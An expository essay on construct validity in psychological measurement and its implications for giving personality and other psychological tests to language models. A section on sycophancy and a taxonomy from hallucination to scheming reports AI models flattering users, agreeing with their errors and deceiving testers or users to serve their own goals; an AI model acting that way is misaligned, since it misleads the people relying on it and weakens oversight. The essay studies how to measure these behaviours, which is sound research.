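# Construct validity problems in human psychology and their effect on the psychological study of language models

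## What a psychological construct is and how a measure of it is validated

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures attributes such as intelligence, anxiety and extraversion. Psychologists can't observe these attributes directly, so they infer them from what people answer or do. They call each attribute a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". An instrument is the questionnaire or task used to measure a construct, with its fixed items and scoring rule. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score on the instrument as a measure of that construct.

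Researchers now give the same tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and report scores for personality, moral values and mental disorders. The meaning of those scores depends on what makes a test valid for people, which psychologists have disputed since long before these models existed.

### From extraversion to a number

Extraversion is one of the "Big Five", the broad traits that many personality researchers use to describe how people differ. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, built a 60-item questionnaire to measure all five. They began by defining the traits, and drew on earlier research to divide extraversion into three narrower traits, or facets: sociability (wanting to approach and engage with others), assertiveness (being willing to express opinions and goals around other people) and energy level. If they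 had defined extraversion as sociability alone, answers to the items would have correlated more strongly with one another, but the scale would have predicted less.

To write the items, Soto and John next searched 885 adjectives and 2,552 short phrases on which a panel of Oregon adults had rated themselves. They looked for wording that was closely related to one facet and only weakly to others. "Act as a leader" correlated .36 with "assertive" but only .26 with "outgoing" (a correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none), so they assigned it to assertiveness. They combined it with the adjective "dominant" to make the item "Is dominant, acts as a leader". They tested 110 candidate items on another 1,000 adults and kept twelve for each trait.

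Half of the twelve items are reverse-keyed, which means that agreement indicates a low level of the trait. They are included because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Such a person gains points on one half of the scale and loses them on the other.

An extra-short form, the *BFI-2-XS*, has three extraversion items: "tends to be quiet", "is dominant, acts as a leader" and "is full of energy". EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, lists the answers as running from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Suppose someone answers 2, 4 and 5. The first item is reverse-keyed, so its score is 6 minus the answer, or 4. The total is 13 out of a possible 15.

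The arithmetic does not show whether a score of 13 is an amount of extraversion. A first check is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is systematic rather than random error. Soto and John report .88 for the consistency of the twelve items with one another and .84 for the match between scores taken eight weeks apart.

Factor analysis, a second check, looks for a small number of dimensions that would account for the correlations among items. If people who call themselves outgoing also call themselves energetic and seldom call themselves quiet, one dimension can summarize all three answers. The resulting pattern is called the factor structure. Soto and John used a closely related method, principal components analysis, on the fifteen facet scores of 1,000 internet volunteers. The first five components had eigenvalues of 4.05, 2.16, 1.90, 1.60 and 1.32, and the sixth only 0.56.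 An eigenvalue of 1 here represents as much variation as one facet score contains, so the first five components together accounted for about 74% of the variation in the fifteen scores. Each facet was also associated mainly with the trait it was meant to belong to.

Researchers have to interpret the dimensions that the method finds. When Soto and John analysed the sixty raw items instead of the facet scores, they found a sixth component that reflected respondents' habit of agreeing with items. This component was as real a pattern in the data as the other five, but it was not a personality trait in the intended sense.

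Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence about what a score means. Content validity is the extent to which the items cover the construct as defined. An extraversion scale that asked only about parties would lack it. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. For example, students' ratings of themselves correlated .56 on average, across the five traits, with ratings by someone who knew them well. Discriminant validity is not correlating strongly with measures of different constructs. A student's own rating on one trait and the acquaintance's rating on another correlated only .11 on average. Criterion validity is correlation with an outcome that is of interest in its own right. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, most students with high engineering scores on a vocational test had become engineers 19 years later.

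### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Criterion validity requires an accepted outcome, or criterion, to compare test scores with. An employer can check whether a block-stacking test picks out good workers by seeing how well they work. Anxiety and extraversion have no such criterion, and a psychiatrist's rating may be no better than the test it is supposed to check. Cronbach and Meehl addressed this problem after serving on an American Psychological Association committee that had to decide what test publishers should prove.

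Their invented example is a test, X, that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But a claim that X measures proneness to anxiety has to be weighed against other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat when they fail. The investigator therefore collects more evidence. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Among patients, those diagnosed with an anxiety state score highest and those diagnosed as psychopathic score lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, although a test of ambition should correlate with them. These near-zero correlations matter as much as the other results because they make the ambition explanation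 implausible.

The expectations come from a theory, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. It describes how a construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so we will know exactly what anxiety is when we know all the laws in which it occurs. They therefore required investigators to confirm a range of different predictions, drawn from a theory explicit enough for others to reject. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor one. An investigator who changes the theory in response has to collect fresh data before relying on the new version.

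They also wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The same test scores can support one interpretation but not another.

They acknowledged a weakness in this account. Psychology works with "crude, half-explicit formulations", so its networks are loose, and so is the meaning of its constructs. According to *Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023), their approach has still dominated psychological research for 70 years with little debate, and researchers rarely define the word "construct".

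### Borsboom's causal account

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. This definition does not require a nomological network.

Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the argument at length. It first argues that psychology has no theoretical network tight enough to single out one construct. If the theory of intelligence is only that it correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, many things besides intelligence fit that description. It also argues that a correlation with an attribute is not enough to make something a measure of it. Height and weight correlate at about .80, but nobody uses a scale to measure height. Even if the loudness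 of thunder tracked the brightness of lightning perfectly, an instrument for one would not measure the other. In both cases, there is no causal path from the attribute to the reading.

Borsboom claims that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their IQ scores. The claim leaves open what produces any single person's score.

This account requires a commitment that many psychologists would rather avoid. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that a test can be valid in this sense only if some form of scientific realism is true (roughly, if the unobservable things in scientific theories can really exist). Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, points out the odd result that a test could be valid yet useless, if it picks up the attribute only faintly under a lot of noise. Borsboom would accept this, since the dissertation separates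 whether a test measures the right attribute from how well it does so. That answer is consistent, but it means that calling a test "valid" says less in its favor than most users of tests suppose.

The two accounts lead researchers to do different work. Cronbach and Meehl would have them test many predicted relations between the score and other things. They also recommended watching people take the test, but only as one kind of evidence among several. For Borsboom and colleagues, validation mainly means finding out what happens between reading "is full of energy" and ticking 4, and whether a person's energy has anything to do with it. By that standard the evidence for the BFI-2 is rather one-sided, because nearly all of it consists of correlations.

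### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, write this as P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ), where xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ is all the text before it, and θ stands for the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers learned in training. To produce an answer, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary.

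Language models are trained in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge number of books, articles and websites. Post-training then uses a much smaller set of human-made examples, or human judgements of the model's answers, to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Most psychological studies test models that have been through both phases, so a high score for agreeableness may partly reflect a company's decisions about how its assistant should talk.

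To give a language model a questionnaire, the researcher puts an item into a prompt, for instance "I am someone who is full of energy", adds the five options and asks for a number. The researcher also has to make several choices that have no real equivalent on paper. They can put each item into a new conversation, where the model has no record of the others, or put all sixty into one conversation, where the earlier answers become part of the text from which the model predicts the next answer. Because answers can vary between runs, researchers often ask the same item many times and report the average. They may also reword the item, shuffle the options or add a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which introduces software for such experiments, notes that researchers often don't report the details of what they did.

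These details can change the result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which Oh and Demberg relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". The new labels reversed many of the preferences that earlier work had found in GPT models.

In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) define the wider field, also called machine psychology, as the study of a model's behaviour, through the relation between inputs and outputs, with methods from the behavioural sciences. They are wary of questionnaires because self-report is already doubtful in people and, in models, varies greatly with the prompt. They would therefore treat a score as a property of one model under one prompt, not of the model in general. They prefer experiments that test a stated hypothesis (if the system has ability X, it should do Y, and otherwise Z) and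 use controls to rule out other routes to Y. They also want old tasks reworded, because a model trained on the originals may simply reproduce them.

### The inheritance argument

The main reason for caution about borrowed tests can be called the inheritance argument. It runs as follows.

1. Psychological instruments have known weaknesses when people take them.
2. A researcher who gives such an instrument to a model keeps its items, its scoring rule and the name of its construct, and with them whatever is wrong with them.
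3. The evidence in the instrument's favour came from people, and does not by itself cover a model.
4. A model's score therefore starts out with the instrument's faults and without its credentials.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers do the validation work Cronbach and Meehl asked for, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Some weaknesses of these measures may not carry over to language models. A vague definition of the construct is still a problem when a model answers the questionnaire, but a weakness that lies in the human respondent, such as boredom at item 200, may not be. Researchers have to work out case by case which weaknesses carry over.

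The argument depends most on its third step, which holds on either theory of validity. If validation supports an interpretation of scores and not the test itself, then, as Lin argues, changing the respondent changes what the score could mean. The laws in Cronbach and Meehl's network are about people, and some involve observations that can't be made of a model, such as sweating palms and ratings by fraternity brothers. On the causal account, the attribute must first exist in the thing tested. A model may endorse "I worry about the future", but Lin points out that anxiety in people presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that can come to harm, and nobody has established that current models have these.

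Ye and colleagues use "construct", for models, to mean a systematic pattern of responses, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind it. This is reasonable and avoids the question of whether a model can be anxious, but it does not remove the need for evidence. If "extraversion" is only a name for how a model answers twelve items, a reader has no grounds for predicting the model's other behaviour until someone shows that the answers correlate with it.

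The argument shows a gap in the evidence, which doesn't prove that the tests fail on models. In some respects, models are easier to study than people. The extra-short questionnaire exists partly because people get tired, but models don't. A researcher can give a model the same item thousands of times, using every order of options and dozens of wordings, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the last. By comparison, Soto and John got a second round of answers from 110 students. Repeated testing is useful, especially for distinguishing a stable pattern from an effect of phrasing. But a thousand answers to one item show only how the model answers that item, and researchers still have to establish what the answers indicate.

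Access to a model's internals could provide stronger evidence that a test is valid. Borsboom imagines being asked to change a person's attitude to the United Nations by just enough to move their expected score on one item from .90 to .92, and writes that anyone who could do this would have the strongest possible evidence for the test's validity. Nobody can do this to a person, but researchers can try it with a model whose parameters are public, by altering an internal pattern of activity and checking whether the questionnaire answers and the rest of the behaviour change together. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) calls for combining behavioural experiments with the inspection of internals in this way. Hagendorff and colleagues are more cautious, because behaviour is often too complex to predict from what researchers understand of the internals, and companies do not disclose the workings of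 many leading models. Even if altering a pattern raised extraversion scores, the pattern might represent only a preference for cheerful words rather than extraversion.

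## The jingle and jangle fallacies and the growing number of constructs

Soto and John's evidence supports one extraversion scale. It may not apply to other questionnaires with the same name, because they may measure something else. Assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name is called the jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904. In 1927, Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two measures capture different things because their names differ.

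*Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (2025) illustrates the jingle fallacy with two measures called "orderliness", one containing the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything". A spontaneous person with a tidy desk could score low on the first and high on the second. Its example of the jangle fallacy is grit, roughly the tendency to persist with long-term goals. Grit may be little more than a new name for conscientiousness, the Big Five trait that covers being organized, hard-working and dependable.

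Researchers have to look past the names to decide whether grit is the same construct as conscientiousness. In *Read My Lips*, which is about the psychology of work, Bowling, Sessa and colleagues require a new construct to differ from existing ones both in its definition and in the data. Psychologists can usually word the definitions so that they differ. New constructs more often fail to differ in the data, and measurement error can hide this failure. If two questionnaires each have a reliability of .70 and their errors are unrelated, their scores will correlate at only about .70 even if they measure exactly the same thing. A researcher who sees that correlation may conclude that the constructs are related but distinct, even though measurement error alone explains why it is below 1.

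A shared method can have the opposite effect and push the correlation up, because when the same people fill in both questionnaires, their answering habits affect both scores. So researchers should compare a correlation with the highest value the two reliabilities allow, and preferably get the scores from different sources. They can also check whether grit scores predict anything, such as finishing a degree, that conscientiousness scores don't already predict.

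Psychologists sometimes draw distinctions that the people answering their questionnaires do not. Bowling and colleagues compare three items from scales of transformational, servant and ethical leadership, about whether a supervisor considers the moral consequences of decisions, holds employees to high ethical standards, and sets an ethical example. A psychologist can tell these apart, but an employee may answer all three from a general impression of how ethical the boss is, in which case the responses reflect one construct instead of three.

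### How many constructs psychology has

In *A Fragmented Field*, Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) combined two large American Psychological Association databases that cover the past 30 years of research. They found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year and use most of the measures very few times. Davies and Pickett, two behavioural scientists in New Zealand's public service, put the study's count at 43,000 new measures since 1993, or roughly 1,400 a year, and say that 53% never appeared outside the paper that introduced them.

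The online supplement to *A fragmented field* quantifies how use is spread across measures with the Hill-Shannon diversity, D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is measure i's share of all uses. D is 10 if ten measures are used equally often, and close to 1 if one measure gets nearly all the use. For psychology as a whole, D is 1,626. It is 919 in personality and social psychology, 132 in cognitive psychology, and 499 in health and clinical psychology, where a few instruments such as the Beck Depression Inventory dominate.

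Many of these measures share names. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) found 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire", 15 called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale" in the association's test database. The title refers to an old joke that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes, because nobody wants to use anyone else's. Elson, Hussey and colleagues want journals to demand evidence that a new measure isn't redundant before publishing studies that use it.

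Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) replied to Elson and colleagues in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, arguing that some of this growth is a normal part of science. A questionnaire written for one language or age group may need changes before it works in another. A single name can also cover several theories. Researchers disagree about what psychopathy is, for example, so they need several measures for the competing views. Psychologists have also built many tests of general mental ability, and the close agreement among them is some of the best evidence for the construct. That evidence would not exist if everyone had settled on one test early.

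The mental ability example is persuasive, but it depends on researchers comparing the tests, and a measure that nobody uses after its first paper contributes nothing to such a comparison. Iliescu and colleagues expect most new measures to disappear quickly and a few to become widely used, so the low rate of reuse is not in itself a problem for their view. The trend over time is harder for them to explain. Anvari and colleagues found growing fragmentation and no movement toward agreement on constructs or measures, so competition between measures doesn't seem to be bringing many of them into wide use.

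According to Bowling and colleagues, personality psychologists once studied "will to achieve", "dependability", "prudence" and "self-control" as separate constructs, and took decades to combine them into conscientiousness. The early variety was useful because researchers later merged the constructs. Researchers have weak incentives to do this, since a paper that introduces a construct can collect thousands of citations. Bowling and colleagues want work psychologists to stop introducing constructs for a time. This seems drastic, but they report that the number of constructs in their field has more than doubled since 2013.

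### Comparing names with wording

In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) used an embedding model to look for both fallacies automatically. An embedding model is a language model that turns text into a vector (here a list of 768 numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

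They used the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of 4,452 items and 459 scales. They embedded every item and averaged the embeddings for each scale to get one vector per scale. They also embedded the 277 construct names, so they could compare any two scales by content and by name. Similar names with dissimilar content suggest a jingle, and dissimilar names with similar content suggest a jangle.

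Wulff and Mata needed thresholds for deciding whether two scales were similar enough to count as measuring the same construct. They reasoned that personality involves at least five constructs. If the scales were spread evenly over five, about 80% of pairs would involve different constructs, so they treated the least similar 80% as different. They also assumed there were at most 100 constructs, in which case about 1% of pairs would involve the same construct, so they treated the most similar 1% as the same. For scale content, pairs with a cosine similarity below .37 counted as different and pairs above .64 counted as the same.

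They found 340 candidate jingles and 164 candidate jangles by these criteria. The totals depend on the thresholds, which they call arbitrary but principled, but the ratio of jingles to jangles stays similar. Only 5.9% of the candidate jingles, about 20, involve scales for the same construct. The rest involve scales whose names are near-synonyms, such as "friendliness" and "amiability", where one scale has items about bad moods and the other has items about warming up quickly to people. In one candidate jangle, a "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale from different inventories share seven items, including "follow a schedule".

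Better names for scales reduce jingle and jangle fallacies but don't eliminate them. Broad names create jingle fallacies by grouping dissimilar scales, and narrow names create jangle fallacies by separating similar ones. Wulff and Mata cut the number of candidate fallacies by 58% when they regrouped the scales under 68 names.

Similar wording is fair evidence that people's answers to two scales will be correlated. On scales the model had not seen in training, its predictions correlated .63 on average with the strength of the correlations in people's answers, so wording accounted for roughly 40% (.63 squared) of the differences in how strongly scales correlate. The comparison ignored direction, counting a strong negative correlation the same as a strong positive one. Embeddings can therefore suggest that two scales are about the same subject without showing whether people who score high on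 one also score high on the other.

People's answers may also depend on wording. *What are we really measuring?* (2026) argues that items can form a factor because they share vocabulary, not because they reflect one psychological process. If so, part of the agreement between embeddings and questionnaire data comes from the language of the items. *Beyond redundancy* (2026) recommends using both kinds of evidence, but they are not fully independent.

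This matters more when a language model fills in the questionnaire, because it is trained largely to learn how words occur together. It could give similar answers to similarly worded scales even if nothing else in its behaviour connects them. Models' answers can also fail to separate the different Big Five traits. To establish whether two constructs are the same in a model, researchers need more than correlations between questionnaires. They also need evidence from the model's behaviour outside questionnaires.

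### Sycophancy, one name for several behaviours

AI researchers also name their own constructs, and sycophancy shows how a jingle develops. In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people to gain something from them. AI researchers mostly dropped the motive from the meaning. They first used the word for models that agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong, and later extended it to praise, emotional reassurance and accepting the user's framing of a problem.

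In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission or tone. Forty-four papers covered open agreement with a user's factual or logical error, while only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities or status.

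They also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Their average ratings were very reliable (.96), as expected when averaging over a hundred people, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only .18. Some of this disagreement may come from how people use the scale, since one expert's +1 may be another's +3, but some of it was about which behaviours count as sycophantic. Experts rated deference to a user's position about equally sycophantic whether it was open (1.13) or subtle (1.20). But among behaviours directed at the person, they rated open ones, such as unwarranted praise, as more sycophantic (1.15) than subtle ones, such as leaving out feedback that might hurt (0.14, close to neutral).

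Experts can disagree about what "sycophancy" means even when the behaviours it covers go together, so models' scores are more direct evidence of whether they do. SycEval is a benchmark that measures whether a model gives in when a user disputes a factual answer. ELEPHANT measures how much a model validates users, answers indirectly and accepts their framing when they ask for advice. Ye and colleagues report that Gemini, Google's model, was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. The two benchmarks probably measure different behaviours, because if they measured the same trait, at least one would have to be badly wrong. However, Gemini is a family of models, so a difference in version could explain some of the reversal. Correlations across many models would be stronger evidence than one model's rank.

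The shared name can make results appear to conflict. OpenAI reported that it had made changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, yet the model remained substantially sycophantic on the ELEPHANT benchmark. Both can be true if the changes affected only some of the behaviours that researchers call sycophancy.

Research on models' internal representations supports splitting sycophancy into separate constructs. Vennemeyer and colleagues, whose results Ye and colleagues summarize, found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise have separable internal representations. By altering a model's internal activity, researchers can strengthen or weaken either behaviour without doing the same to the other. Borsboom could only imagine this kind of causal evidence for people. The two behaviours could still have a common origin. In the survey, 88.7% of the experts agreed that training on human preferences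 is the primary cause of sycophancy, and such training could produce both behaviours by separate routes.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, make the best case for keeping a single name. They had people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The final eight items form three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (for example, "showed excessive flattery") and excitement ("appeared excited to engage with A", where A is the user). A one-factor model fitted the ratings significantly worse. But a general factor shared by all eight items accounted for 70% of the variation in total scores in one sample and 61% in another.

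The conversations may explain part of that general factor. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to be agreeable and flattering or to challenge the user, so agreement and flattery varied together by design. The total score also hides opposite relations with trust. People trusted a chatbot less when it seemed more obsequious (correlations of −.26 and −.34 in the two samples) and more when it seemed more excited (.24 and .25). For the total, the correlations were only −.08 and −.11, which on their own would suggest that sycophancy has almost nothing to do with trust.

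Rehani and colleagues then had language models do the rating, and the models seem to have distinguished the three factors less clearly. On the five-point scale, people rated the flattering chatbots only about 0.4 points higher on excitement than the challenging ones, while GPT-4's scores differed by about 2.2 points. The comparison is inexact because the models rated a larger set of conversations, but GPT-4 may have been rating excitement from a general impression of sycophancy, much as an employee might rate a supervisor from a general impression.

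### Hallucination, sycophancy, overconfidence and deception

The jangle fallacy is a risk wherever separate groups of researchers study neighbouring problems. Some study hallucination, in which a model makes up facts or sources. Others study sycophancy, overconfidence (expressing more certainty than the model's accuracy justifies) or strategic deception of the people who test models. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put all of these into one taxonomy of deception, which they define as output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs in recipients. Their definition doesn't require intent.

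They classify each case by what the model misrepresents, how goal-directed the behavior is, and whether the model fabricates something, omits something or misleads with true statements. This classification shows that benchmark coverage is uneven, which researchers could easily have missed if they looked at one community's benchmarks at a time. All 50 benchmarks surveyed test fabrication, but only nine test omission and only three touch on true but misleading statements.

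Hallucination and sycophancy share an effect on the reader, but the taxonomy doesn't establish that they are the same construct, and Shi and colleagues don't say that they are. In their example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and be producing plausible text. It may have contrary evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or the user's false belief may serve a goal the model has, such as keeping the user engaged. On Borsboom's account of validity, a benchmark that scores only the sentence can't be a valid measure of any one of these causes, because the sentence is identical in all three cases.

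The broad name can also mislead readers. Most people take deception to involve intent, so someone who reads that a model scored high on a deception benchmark may not realise that the benchmark counts made-up citations. Ye and colleagues object that the taxonomy extends the meaning of sycophancy from a pattern in a model's output to the effects on what users believe, which most studies of sycophancy don't measure. Fixing a jangle by using one broad name can create a jingle, the same trade-off that Wulff and Mata found among personality scales.

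Researchers would need more than a shared definition to show that two of these labels refer to the same thing. If hallucination and overconfidence were the same, for example, their scores across many models should correlate about as highly as the reliability of the benchmarks allows. But the benchmarks must not count the same answers, because a false fact stated with confidence could raise both scores, just as seven shared items link "conscientiousness" to "organization". More capable models may also do better on both benchmarks for unrelated reasons, so it would help to compare models of similar ability. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (2024) suggests a related sign of a jangle, which is that studies with different designs keep giving more similar results than chance would produce.

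Interventions would be more informative than correlations. If every method that reduced false confidence also reduced made-up facts by a similar amount, the case for treating them as one construct would be strong. A single method that reliably changed one but not the other would show that they are at least partly distinct, as steering did for agreement and praise.

A simple experiment can separate many cases of hallucination from sycophancy. The researcher asks a question neutrally, then asks it again in a new conversation and adds that the user believes a particular wrong answer. If the model is wrong both times, it probably lacks the information. If it answers correctly the first time but repeats the user's error the second time, it had the correct answer and agreed with the user anyway. Researchers can also examine the model's internal representations, since Shi and colleagues note that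 a model may represent the correct answer even when its output is false. Determining whether the agreement is strategic requires further evidence, such as whether the model agrees more often when agreement would serve one of its goals.

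## Questionable measurement practices

Scores from a well-established scale can be impossible to interpret if researchers reword or drop items, or don't report which version they used. Flake and Fried (2020) call these questionable measurement practices in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, which defines them as decisions that raise doubts about the validity of a study's measures and therefore about its conclusions. The term covers ignorance and careless omission as well as deliberate misrepresentation. They focus on reporting because readers can't judge a decision that a paper doesn't mention.

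### Six questions about a measure

They want every study to answer six questions.

1. What is the construct? Without a definition, researchers have little to guide their later choices.
2. Why and how did you select the measure? Psychologists have at least 280 scales for depression alone. The choice can change the result: the correlation between loneliness and extraversion ranges from −.19 to −.44 depending on the scales.
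3. What measure did you use? The Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression exists in versions with 6, 17, 21, 24 and 29 items.
4. How did you turn the answers into a score? There are 1,023 ways to add up a ten-item questionnaire, because each item can be in the total or out of it (2¹⁰ − 1, as at least one has to be in).
5. Did you modify the measure, and if so, how and why? Researchers have scored one laboratory test of aggression, the competitive reaction time task, in over 150 ways across 130 publications.
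6. Did you create the measure on the fly? If so, the paper should explain why no existing measure would do, and admit it if there is no validity evidence.

Good answers don't make a measure valid, since a researcher can be completely open about using a bad scale.

These practices overlap with p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. A researcher who scores a questionnaire five ways and reports only the significant result is doing both. But p-hacking distorts the statistical test, while a poor measure can undermine a study even if its statistics are sound. Suppose a team publishes its plan in advance, recruits thousands of patients and tests a depression treatment with a single statistical analysis. If its depression scale mainly measures tiredness, the result may replicate every time, but it will be about tiredness rather than depression.

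### How often the evidence is missing

Flake, Pek and Hehman (2017), in *Construct Validation in Social and Personality Research*, took a random sample of articles published in 2014 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The 35 articles they coded used 433 scales and cited no earlier validation for 46% of them. Of the 301 scales with more than one item, 124 had no cited source. For 97 of those, the only evidence was a reliability coefficient, usually coefficient alpha, which reflects how consistently the items agree. Three had a factor analysis, and the other 24 had no such evidence.

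Researchers had modified 19% of the scales they cited, so a citation doesn't establish that the version they used was valid. Flake and colleagues read only the method sections, so they may have missed some evidence elsewhere in the articles. Many of the scales without a source were also too short for a factor analysis. Even so, readers of these articles often couldn't have checked what a score meant.

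Replication projects can repeat the measurement problems of the original studies. According to a review cited by Flake and Fried, 34 of the 43 item-based scales in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published studies, appeared to be ad hoc. *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* examined 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* and found that researchers had created the vast majority for a single study without validating them first.

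### The dispute over fifteen questionnaires

A scale may be valid even if nobody has reported the evidence. In *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, Hussey and Hughes (2020) tested the validity of 15 questionnaires with data from 144,496 online sessions. The questionnaires contained 26 scales, including the five in the Big Five Inventory, the predecessor of Soto and John's questionnaire.

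Of the 26 scales, 88% looked good when judged only by whether their items agreed with one another. All of them gave acceptably stable scores over time, and 73% fitted the intended factor structure at least partly. But only 4% passed tests of measurement invariance, which check whether an instrument relates to its construct in the same way in two groups (here men and women, and younger and older people). Only one scale passed every test. Because the scales did worst on the tests that researchers report least, Hussey and Hughes suspected widespread "hidden invalidity". They also coined the term "v-hacking" for choosing validity tests and cutoffs that make a measure look good.

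Schimmack replied on the blog Replication Index that Hussey and Hughes had left out convergent and discriminant validity, so they had never examined how much of an extraversion score reflects extraversion. Schimmack also objected to their statistical model, which assumed that only the trait makes a scale's items correlate. The habit of agreeing with items, which Soto and John also found, weakens the correlations between ordinary and reverse-keyed items, so a model that ignores it will fit badly even if the scale works. Hussey and Hughes had argued that researchers who simply add up items implicitly accept this model. Schimmack answered that researchers use reverse-keyed items because they expect some people to agree out of habit.

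In a later post on Replication Index, Schimmack fitted models to the inventory's 44 items with and without factors for answering habits. The comparative fit index, for which .95 is a common threshold and 1 is the maximum, was .953 with these factors and .734 without them. The Big Five scales failed the invariance analysis overall mainly because of its first step, which tests whether the disputed model fits each group. They passed 17 of the 20 later tests by Hussey and Hughes's criteria.

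Schimmack's reply is convincing about the Big Five Inventory, but that inventory accounts for only five of the 26 scales. Adding convergent and discriminant correlations wouldn't necessarily show whether the other 21 are valid. *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity* argues that the usual methods allow almost any measure to pass as "validated", partly because researchers revise their theory after a prediction fails.

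### The choices a language model study adds

A researcher who gives a questionnaire to a language model faces all six of Flake and Fried's questions, plus additional decisions. The table lists seven of these additional decisions, with options for each that a reviewer would probably accept.

| Choice | Defensible options |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The published item, or the item rewritten to address "you" |
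| Order of answer options | "Disagree strongly" first, or "agree strongly" first |
| Persona | None, or "You are a helpful assistant" |
| Sampling temperature | 0, or 1 |
| Refusals | Leave the item out, ask again, or score it as the midpoint |
| Conversation | A new one for each item, or one for the whole questionnaire |
| Model version | The newest, or an older one that other studies used |

For one version of the model, the first six choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 96 ways to run the study. Including the second version doubles this to 192, of which a typical paper might report one.

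Suppose the 96 extraversion scores are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 3.4 on a five-point scale and a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest would be about 2.9 and the highest about 3.9. If people also average 3.4, one team could report that the model is more extraverted than the average person and another that it is less extraverted, and both could defend their methods.

Statistical significance offers little protection against this problem. If scores from repeated runs of one setup also have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.006. Both teams would find a highly significant difference from the human average without p-hacking. The extra runs make the score for one setup very precise, but they provide no information about the other 95 setups.

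The problem is also easier to expose with models, since a researcher can run all 96 versions and publish the full range of results. The main obstacle is that a company can change or withdraw a model after the study. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends recording the provider, model version, date and settings, archiving the exact prompts and raw outputs, and checking results across prompts, settings and models.

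### What the audits found

Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, audited 25 studies from June 2022 to September 2023, which had used 34 tests and assessments on language models. They took seven requirements from professional standards for human testing:

- evidence that the scores are reliable
- evidence that the test measures what the study says it does
- a format the model can handle
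- test material that the model hasn't seen in training
- validity for every model compared
- validated translations
- a transparent procedure that others can repeat

None of the 25 studies showed that it met all the requirements, although the requirements for translations and model comparisons didn't apply to every study. Most gave no evidence of validity. Ten compared several models, but only one of the ten examined validity for each model. Nine changed the test items, which is a sensible precaution against memorized answers. A reworded test needs validating again, but only one of the nine checked that the new items worked like the old ones.

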